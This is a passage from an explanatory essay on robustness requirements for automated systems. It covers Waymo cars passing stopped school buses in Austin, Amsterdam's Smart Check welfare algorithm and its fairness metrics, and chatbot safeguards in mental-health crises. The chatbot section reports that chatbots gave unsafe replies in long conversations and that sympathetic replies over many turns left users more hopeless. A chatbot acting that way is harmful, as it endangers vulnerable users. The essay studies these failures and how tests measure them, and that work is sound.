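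The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but took none off the road. Waymo had finished installing the remedy on 17 November, so the recall only made an existing repair official. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but the filing describes only one. The filing also defines the corrected behaviour but gives no rate of further school bus passes at which the remedy would count as inadequate.

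In early December the district offered to help. Hafezizadeh provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. For four hours, district staff did whatever the company's engineers asked. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which makes sense if the software has trouble recognizing some buses' lights. The session could not have shown that the problem was solved. Even if the cars had made 100 approaches without a mistake, the true failure rate could still have been close to 3%. The parking lot also had no other traffic.

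The cameras recorded more passes on 1, 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the district's total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reported that children were visible in seven of the 22 videos a local broadcaster identified.

Waymo reported "material improvement" since the update. There were five passes in the eight weeks after the district's letter, compared with 1.5 a week before, but schools were closed for some of that time. If buses ran for five or six of the eight weeks, the old rate would have produced eight or nine passes, and the drop to five could easily be chance. Waymo may have had better evidence from its own records. The district considered even one pass too many and again asked for a halt. Atlanta's school district made the same request, according to Education Week (2026).

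### The morning of 12 January

The last of those five passes had a different cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane.

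1. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo.
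5. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. The software had also behaved correctly up to the point when it asked for help. The incident might have counted as a success under a requirement that covered only the software, since the car recognised that it might be facing a school bus, stopped, and consulted a person when it was unsure.

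It made no difference to the children at the kerb that a person had caused the mistake, because the car still passed the bus. The person on East Oltorf Street introduced a mistake that the software had so far avoided, unlike the attentive clerk in the parking permit example, who made up for the software's mistakes. The November 2025 update could not have prevented it, because that update concerned cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus. The district's demand would have prevented it whatever the cause, because 7:55 a.m. fell within the hours when the district wanted the cars off the road.

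The requirement therefore has to cover the whole system, including the remote worker, the question on the worker's screen and the rule for how the car responds to the answer. NHTSA had already defined the system this broadly in its information request of 3 December, as everything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. The agency also asked what part remote assistance plays at stopped school buses and what criteria determine when a worker may let a car proceed. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how much driverless car companies rely on such workers.

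Testing the whole system means measuring the workers' errors as well as the software's. Suppose workers answer one question in 100 wrong, and the cars send them 50 such questions a week. The cars would then pass a bus about once every two weeks, even with perfect software. Waymo could lower that number by training the workers, showing them better video, or requiring two of them to agree before a car moves. It could also keep the car stopped whenever its sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the worker replies. This rule would sometimes leave a car waiting behind an empty parked bus, delaying other drivers.

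The reason the worker said no is still unknown. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. The worker may have had a poor view, been asked an ambiguous question, felt pressure to answer quickly or been careless, and each of these causes would call for a different remedy.

### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether the remedy in a recall was adequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three-quarters of the cars the company owns. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had counted happened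 after Waymo had finished installing the update.

This shows that the update did not stop the passes, but not that it was useless. Waymo dates the widespread fault to about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, and the period since is much longer. If there had been ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the next four, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by a quarter. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing, notes that the total count is confidential.

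Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received "no citations since March". Both statements can be true, since the later incidents may all have happened between November and March.

If the claim about citations is accurate, it is fairly good evidence that the cars have improved, at least in Austin. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the autumn 2025 rate the district's cameras would have recorded about 30 passes in that time. The evidence is much weaker for places where buses have no cameras, because a pass that nobody films is unlikely to lead to a citation. Waymo also didn't say in its statement what it had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the remote workers or the cars' routes made the difference.

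In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because of a similar failure to stay stopped, this time for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A requirement written only for school buses would not have covered this failure, although an officer's raised hand and a bus's stop arm both mean that a driver must wait.

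### Who spoke for the children

Adults made the case on the children's behalf, and there is no sign that anyone asked the pupils themselves. The district's lawyers wrote the letter, its police judged the videos, and its transport director arranged the test. The district and Waymo are the parties to the NTSB investigation. Some parents spoke to a local television station, and one, Natalie Hernandez, wondered about "the what if, what if one day it does happen?"

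This probably made little difference to the acceptance criterion, since children are unlikely to have asked for a looser limit than zero. But they might have added to the list of conditions. Pupils know where they cross, whether they run for the bus before its stop arm is out, and whether they look for a driver's face before stepping into the road, which they can't do when the car has no driver. Two days after the incident on East Oltorf Street, the district reported that a Waymo had passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. Those children and the people who ride with them could have told engineers how long they need to get clear of the road.

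## Amsterdam's welfare-check algorithm and its advisory council of residents

Unlike the pupils in Austin, people on welfare in Amsterdam had a formal way to be heard, because some of them sat on the Participation Council, which advised the city on work and income. In 2021, officials told this council about Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In March 2022, the council advised the officials to stop. The officials instead changed the algorithm, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and abandoned it that November.

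### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant, or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payments may be late while they investigate. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

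The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. Applicants could benefit too, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes keeping people out of such debts as the main aim, ahead of catching fraudsters. The city projected that the algorithm would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

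Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a recent disaster. The national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who received childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Lighthouse Reports analysed the model with the city's cooperation. Its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Amsterdam's model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, also mentions income and housing. The city left out gender and nationality, and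 avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The model flagged an application as "investigation-worthy" if its score exceeded 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer would then check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and someone from another department would decide. A flag did not itself reject the application, but it put the applicant at risk of a home visit and a delayed payment.

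### What the Participation Council advised

The Participation Council had up to 15 members and was made up of residents and representatives of interest groups. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the Smart Check team gave the council a detailed presentation in late 2021 on the algorithm's purpose, its data and inputs, a bias analysis, and changes to how staff would work. Two more meetings followed. Council member Anke van der Vliet, who helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s, recalled, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

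The written advice of March 2022 was that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The members gave three grounds:

- The algorithm was discriminatory, because it treated personal characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk.
- It was disproportionate to process applicants' personal data in this way when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
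- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city acted on the first objection by removing age and other inputs that might introduce bias, and by reducing the total number of inputs. It conceded less on the second, taking more care to show that it used personal data responsibly but still planning to score every application. It partly met the third by publishing an entry in the register and later giving journalists its code, which is far more than most governments have done. But members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city council was "being informed" and had no vote.

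The city did not accept the Participation Council's main advice, which was to stop the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. Open Research Amsterdam later credited the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", although the council had advised against using it.

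Removing a sensitive input is an easy requirement to check, but it doesn't guarantee that a system treats groups equally. Smart Check never used nationality as an input, yet its first version wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens. Other inputs, such as assets, addresses and past benefits, can differ between groups. The city discovered the disparity in May 2022, two months after the Participation Council had warned of discrimination.

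### Four ways to count wrongful flags

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, out of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
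| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one against Dutch applicants. All four describe the same model.

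The city chose to equalise the false positive share because investigating people without cause harms them, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate measures the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. If the model flags 10% of one group and 20% of another, and a third of the flags in each group are wrong, the false discovery rates are equal, but the second group has twice as many wrongful flags for its size. The argument for equalising the false discovery rate is that a flag should be equally likely to be correct for every group.

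An applicant who needs no investigation might care most about the false positive rate, which is the chance of such an applicant being flagged. The table implies that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation, compared with 53% of the Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both groups' false positive share to exactly 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

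Those percentages also depend on whether city staff correctly judged who needed investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If staff were too suspicious of foreigners, some flags counted as correct were wrongful, and the table understates the harm to non-Dutch applicants.

### What a threshold of 0.56 implies

Like the police match threshold, this one implies that one of the two possible errors is worse than the other, and here we can calculate how much worse. Let F be the harm of flagging someone wrongly and M the harm of missing an application that needed investigation. If the probability that an application needs investigation is p, flagging it does an average harm of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging it does an average harm of p × M. The best threshold is the value of p at which these are equal, which is F / (F + M). For a threshold of 0.56, F /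 M is 0.56 / 0.44, so a wrongful flag counts about 1.27 times as much as a missed case.

This calculation assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.56 corresponds to a 56% probability. It also assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that each kind of error is equally bad for everyone. The city may have chosen 0.56 for another reason, such as the number of cases its investigators could handle.

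Welfare applicants are unusually well placed to judge the ratio because both errors can harm the same person. An applicant may face a needless investigation one year and a demand for repayment the next, whereas in the police example the two errors harmed different people. An applicant who thought the investigation three times as bad as the repayment demand would want a threshold of 0.75.

But the scores were probably not calibrated for real applications. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If cases were exactly 50% of the training data and 7% of real applications, and nothing else differed, the correction takes three steps:

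1. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. The training data started from even odds, so the applicant's details must have multiplied the odds by 1.27.
2. Real applications start from odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075 to 1.
3. Multiplying 0.075 by 1.27 gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of about 9%.

So an applicant who scored just above the threshold would have had a 9% chance of needing an investigation. Flagging people at 9% only makes sense if missing a case is about ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. A threshold that had seemed to favour protecting applicants slightly would, on real applications, have strongly favoured catching errors. To flag only people with a true probability above 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

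The real figure could be lower than 9%, because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and more than half of investigations found nothing, but it could also be higher, because caseworkers must have missed some cases. Lighthouse Reports came to the same general conclusion from the pilot results, that the threshold was too low and the model flagged too many people. The threshold would have been easy to raise.

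### A correction that worked in tests

In the May 2022 test, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers, who made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

The data scientists tried to fix the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the link between a foreign background and a high score. In tests of the retrained model, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

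After reweighting, the bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, equalising one measure usually leaves another unequal.

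Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Smaller groups would also provide fewer cases in which to detect unfair treatment.

### What happened with real applicants

During the pilot, the model assessed nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model now made the same kinds of mistakes as the caseworkers. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

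A distribution shift, in this case from past investigations to everyday applications, can undo a fairness correction even if the model stays the same. Suppose reweighting had brought both nationality groups to a false positive share of 13.70% on the earlier data. As calculated above, the false positive rates would then be 34% for non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong and 26% for Dutch ones. The shares would be equal only because the groups differed in the proportion of applicants who needed no investigation. If that proportion were 93% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag about 32% of all non-Dutch applicants and 24% of all Dutch ones.

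That example produces a bias against foreigners, but the pilot showed the reverse, so the change in how many applications needed investigation can't be the whole explanation. Reweighting may have overcorrected, the 2023 applicants may have differed in other ways, or some of the gap may have been chance. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal harder to explain than the excess of flags, and nobody has established its cause.

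The city and the journalists disagree about much of the rest.

| | Open Research Amsterdam, on the city's evaluation | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the pilot | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Apparently better than the old method | Hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation |
| Wrongful flags | Fewer than before | Too many, with more investigations overall |
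| Bias | Inconclusive | Reversed in most cases |

The Algorithm Register gives a third set of dates, April to July, with an end date of September. The pilot may have started in stages, which would explain why Pulitzer Center describes a launch in which a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening.

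The two accounts of performance are harder to reconcile. If a model flags more people and is right about as often as before, it must wrongly flag more people too. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, which makes its account easier to check, although the city ran the analyses on its own records and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. No caseworkers screened applications separately during the pilot, so any comparison with the old method also has to use figures from another period.

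The two sides may be describing the same numbers when they disagree about bias. Suppose that half the applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, a 22% difference. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so it would be fair to call the result inconclusive. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% difference would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, and "inconclusive" would be harder to justify.

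### How certain the city had to be

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. De Koning conceded that the team could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

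No amount of testing could have given the city certainty about the algorithm, and the city had not settled how much certainty would be enough. In the autumn of 2023, Amsterdam's court of audit urged the executive to discuss this question with the city council. The executive accepted the recommendation in its reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), and promised talks in the first half of 2024, by which time the pilot was over.

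If the city had fixed a limit beforehand, it could have calculated how large a pilot it needed. Suppose it had required 95% confidence that neither sex's share of wrongful flags was more than a tenth higher than the other's. If those shares were around 10%, the test would have needed well over 10,000 applications, even for a model with no bias. At the pilot's pace, de Koning's extra year would have added perhaps 4,000 to 6,000. The city would have had to accept a looser limit or run the pilot for years, with the model sending real people to investigators throughout.

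### "Do not build it"

The Participation Council mostly disputed whether the city should build the system at all, a question that comes before any robustness requirement. The city met the council's objection to using age by changing the design. Better test results might have eased some of the worry about proportionality, if the model had spared many people an investigation. But no error rate would have answered the objections that the city should not profile applicants in this way and that voters' representatives had never agreed to it.

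De Zwart objected on similar grounds, questioning whether it is legitimate to judge people by data about their past behaviour. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that Smart Check risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify the risk. IJmker thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as which kinds of profiling are justified, and called these questions "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

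The city had serious reasons to go ahead. Caseworkers already screened every application, but they often made mistakes and had biases of their own. An algorithm's biases are easier to measure, and engineers can sometimes correct them. In its reply to the court of audit, the executive called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary, and said well-designed ones could reduce bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it was also "a decision to go back to the analog process", which was known to be biased against women and Dutch citizens.

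Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated, and said the Participation Council had always pointed this out. But she and other advocates did not accept that the city had to choose between biased caseworkers and an algorithm. They would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork that benefits require, and officials' distrust of people on welfare. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Smart Check cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and IJmker would rather have hired more staff to meet residents in person.

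The pilot's failure supports the Participation Council's fear of discrimination but doesn't settle the larger dispute. A later version might have outperformed the caseworkers with a higher threshold, better data and a longer trial. The council's members could still have objected to profiling, but the city would have had a stronger reply to the charge that Smart Check did little good.

A council that rejects a system can still help improve it if its reasons reach the engineers. The residents gave the 3% fraud rate as a reason why the scheme was disproportionate, and a low rate also explains why a score of 0.56 could mean a probability of only 9%. Not every application that needs investigating is fraudulent, so the 3% figure can't stand in for the rate of problem cases. Still, an engineer who took the objection seriously might have asked how a model trained on data with more than 50% problem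 cases would behave when such cases were rare. That question leads to a robustness requirement that the threshold be tested at the real rate before it is used on anyone.

The Participation Council could only advise. The city council abolished it in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. The city planned to consult organisations that represent people on welfare until it had a new arrangement.

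Caseworkers have gone back to screening applications. In a 2024 letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink wrote that the city cannot prevent bias entirely, since everyone has some. He also announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would burden some people with an investigation they had done nothing to prompt, but they would show how often problems occur among people whom nobody suspects, and whether caseworkers suspect the wrong people. Smart Check's training data could not show either, because it came entirely from past investigations.

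## Chatbots and people in a mental health crisis

People who turn to a chatbot in a mental health crisis have no council to speak for them, as people on welfare in Amsterdam did. Some of the best-known complaints about chatbots have come from bereaved families in court. In August 2025 Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They say the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, assisted in his suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The same week, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

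### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several safeguards. The company trains its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy and refer people to a crisis helpline. It also uses separate software to block replies that break the rules. These safeguards work best in short exchanges. As a conversation gets longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

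A likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a long exchange can pull the next reply away from what the model learned in training. OpenAI made use of this when it tested GPT-5.1 on very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models.

Longer conversations would be riskier even if safeguards did not weaken as a conversation went on. If each reply to a person in crisis had a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, and failures were independent, about 10% of conversations with 20 replies would include at least one unsafe reply, compared with 39% of conversations with 100 replies.

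Risk can also build without any single alarming message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a certain gloomy remark is three times as common among those users as among everyone else. One such remark raises the chance that a user is at risk from 0.15% to about 0.45%, still too low to justify an alarm. Five different remarks, each adding independent evidence of the same strength, raise it to about 27%, but software that judges each message separately would miss this increase.

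*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three small, openly available mental health chatbots. When simulated users mentioned suicide directly, the chatbots provided crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. All three missed some crises when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over many messages. The most common failure was a series of sympathetic replies that each seemed fine on its own. The user expressed hopelessness, the chatbot called the feeling understandable, and the user disclosed more. After 12 to 15 turns, the user was more hopeless than at the start. The testing software deliberately searched for conversations that go wrong, so the results don't measure how often this happens to real people.

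*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives an example of a crisis that a single-message test could not include. A simulated woman insists that she is only a little tired, but mentions in passing that she hasn't eaten for three days, has given away her cat and has cancelled her therapy. When Chacón Sartori repeated identical tests, even the steadiest of three leading models had scores that ranged from 2 to 10 out of 10 on a measure of crisis handling, so one good result is weak evidence that a model handles crises well.

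Most public benchmarks for health AI could not have caught such problems. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, analysed 18,707 consumer questions from six benchmarks. About 92% were single messages, and fewer than 0.7% concerned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

### From a lawsuit to a target

OpenAI probably did not learn of the weakness from the Raines, since it wrote that it had done so "over time". But cases like theirs seem to have hastened the disclosure. The company had planned to say more after its next major update, but said it was publishing early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". OpenAI has since denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager, saying that ChatGPT encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

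The August post also set, in effect, a robustness requirement. Safeguards should remain reliable in long conversations, and the model should still respond appropriately if someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. OpenAI did not specify how reliable the safeguards needed to be.

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan. When the system detected acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a slower "reasoning" model, which follows safety rules more consistently. Parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's and be notified if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the system chooses a model separately for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025). This would do little about risk that builds slowly unless the system also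 considered earlier messages, which OpenAI says it does.

By October, OpenAI had found that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail them.

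The 95% figure is a result, not a minimum that OpenAI promised to meet, so it isn't an acceptance criterion. OpenAI also didn't say whether the figure referred to replies or whole conversations. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only 36% of 20-reply conversations would have no unsafe replies.

OpenAI has since made long conversations a regular part of its testing. In May 2026, it reported tests of GPT-5.5 Instant in which simulated users hold extended conversations with the model, and it included such tests again for GPT-5.6 in July.

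### The gains reported in May 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. A specially trained model writes these notes. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of context within a conversation, then measured how often it gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations.

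| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. The last column assumes that an improvement of 50% means safe responses became one and a half times as common. In that case, at most 67% of responses were safe before, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. The rate could have risen from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. If it meant that unsafe responses fell by half, the starting rate could have been much higher than 67%.

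These cases were deliberately hard, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Either the May tests seem to have been harder than the long conversations of October, or OpenAI seems to have scored them differently, since a rate of 95% can't rise by 50%. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was safer than its predecessor in serious cases where the danger comes from the broader context, but gave no figure.

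### Families in court

Many other lawsuits followed the Raines'. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases. One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died after talking with ChatGPT about philosophy. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib said the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes these conversations convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. If he is right, the harm came from a theme that looks harmless in any one message.

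Eight state attorneys general also announced separate lawsuits on a single day in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

A lawsuit lets families be heard without an invitation from the company, and a court can order the company to hand over records that no survey would reveal. But a wrongful-death suit can begin only after someone has died. The court has to decide whether the company is liable, but it may not have to say how reliable a safeguard should be, and a settlement may set no public standard. The cases also show only the worst outcomes, since people helped by a chatbot have no reason to sue.

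A more reliable chatbot would not satisfy some families. In a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed three of the suits, a bereaved parent objects that OpenAI "is allowed to talk to children". Better test results would not answer this objection or the Amsterdam council's advice to stop.

### People who had used a chatbot in a crisis

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The team recruited respondents in May and June 2025 through the non-profit Mental Health America. Most respondents were under 36, two-thirds were women, and about a third had household incomes below $30,000. The team also interviewed 16 experts, including six clinicians and ten advocates for groups such as students, rural residents and LGBTQ+ people.

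About a third of respondents had no professional, friend or relative available at the time. A third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone. One respondent wanted to talk to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden". Another had been fighting with her boyfriend, who was her only support. Respondents most often used the chatbot to vent (44%), while 19% asked for advice and 11% for information, for example about symptoms.

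Most (79%) were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. One called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" that helped her get through the night until she could phone her therapist.

None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, including those the chatbot had repeatedly told to call one. One respondent became frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. With a sample this small, the true share of people who contact a helpline could be as high as about 6%, but the result fits earlier research in which few people acted on helpline notices in search results.

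The experts agreed that turning to a chatbot is a way of seeking help, but wanted it to lead to contact with another person. They suggested that a chatbot could help users name someone they might contact and practise what to say. Ajmani and colleagues concluded from both groups' answers that a responsible chatbot should make the user readier to take a helpful step and reduce any intention to do harm. The researchers wrote this definition themselves, though much of the evidence for it came from the respondents.

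The respondents probably fared better than most people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis. All had survived, and people harmed by a chatbot may have been less willing to spend 45 minutes writing about it. Only four described themselves as actively suicidal at the time. The team didn't ask for transcripts. It also had no comparison group, so some of those who sought help afterwards might have done so without the chatbot.

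### A requirement that counts only harmful replies

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score called "not_unsafe", the share of responses that contain nothing the company's policy forbids. In tests on self-harm intent, the score rose from 87% to 93% with the October update. This approach differs considerably from what Ajmani and colleagues recommend.

| Part | Counting harmful replies | Building readiness to seek help |
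|---|---|---|
| System | The model | The chatbot and the human help it leads to |
| Behaviour | The reply contains nothing forbidden | The user becomes readier to take a helpful step, and any intention to do harm weakens |
| Condition | Difficult test conversations | A real crisis, perhaps at night, in which the user may refuse a helpline |
| Acceptance criterion | A share of acceptable replies | Not yet defined |

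A chatbot that answered every message with a helpline number could get a perfect score under the first requirement, but it would repeat the behaviour that frustrated Ajmani's respondent.

OpenAI aims to do more than avoid harm. It trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people, and clinicians have written model answers for it. But its test scores may not measure this. In the October announcement, OpenAI said that the new model complied with "desired behaviors" in 92% of mental health tests and 97% of tests on emotional reliance. Apart from rounding, these are the addendum's scores for avoiding forbidden content. The blogger thezvi similarly objected in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's later tests measure policy violations and not whether a response helps the user.

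The narrower requirement is also worth keeping, because one dangerous reply can do irreversible harm and a reviewer can find it in the transcript. But researchers would have to follow a person outside the chat to learn whether they later phoned a friend. Ajmani and colleagues also accept that gradually preparing a user to seek help may be wrong when the danger is immediate.

### Four tests of whole conversations

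Several research teams have built tests in which one AI model plays a person in distress and another scores the chatbot's side of the conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on suicide risk. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) also covers self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and includes conversations that involve no risk. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called MIRROR-Eval to compare general chatbots with companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates users aged 13 to 17.

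| Test | Length | Who set the criteria | Part played by lived experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 20 turns | Clinicians and developers | People with lived experience could comment on a draft |
| K-Bench | Up to 20 turns | Researchers and clinicians | Some source material for the scenarios |
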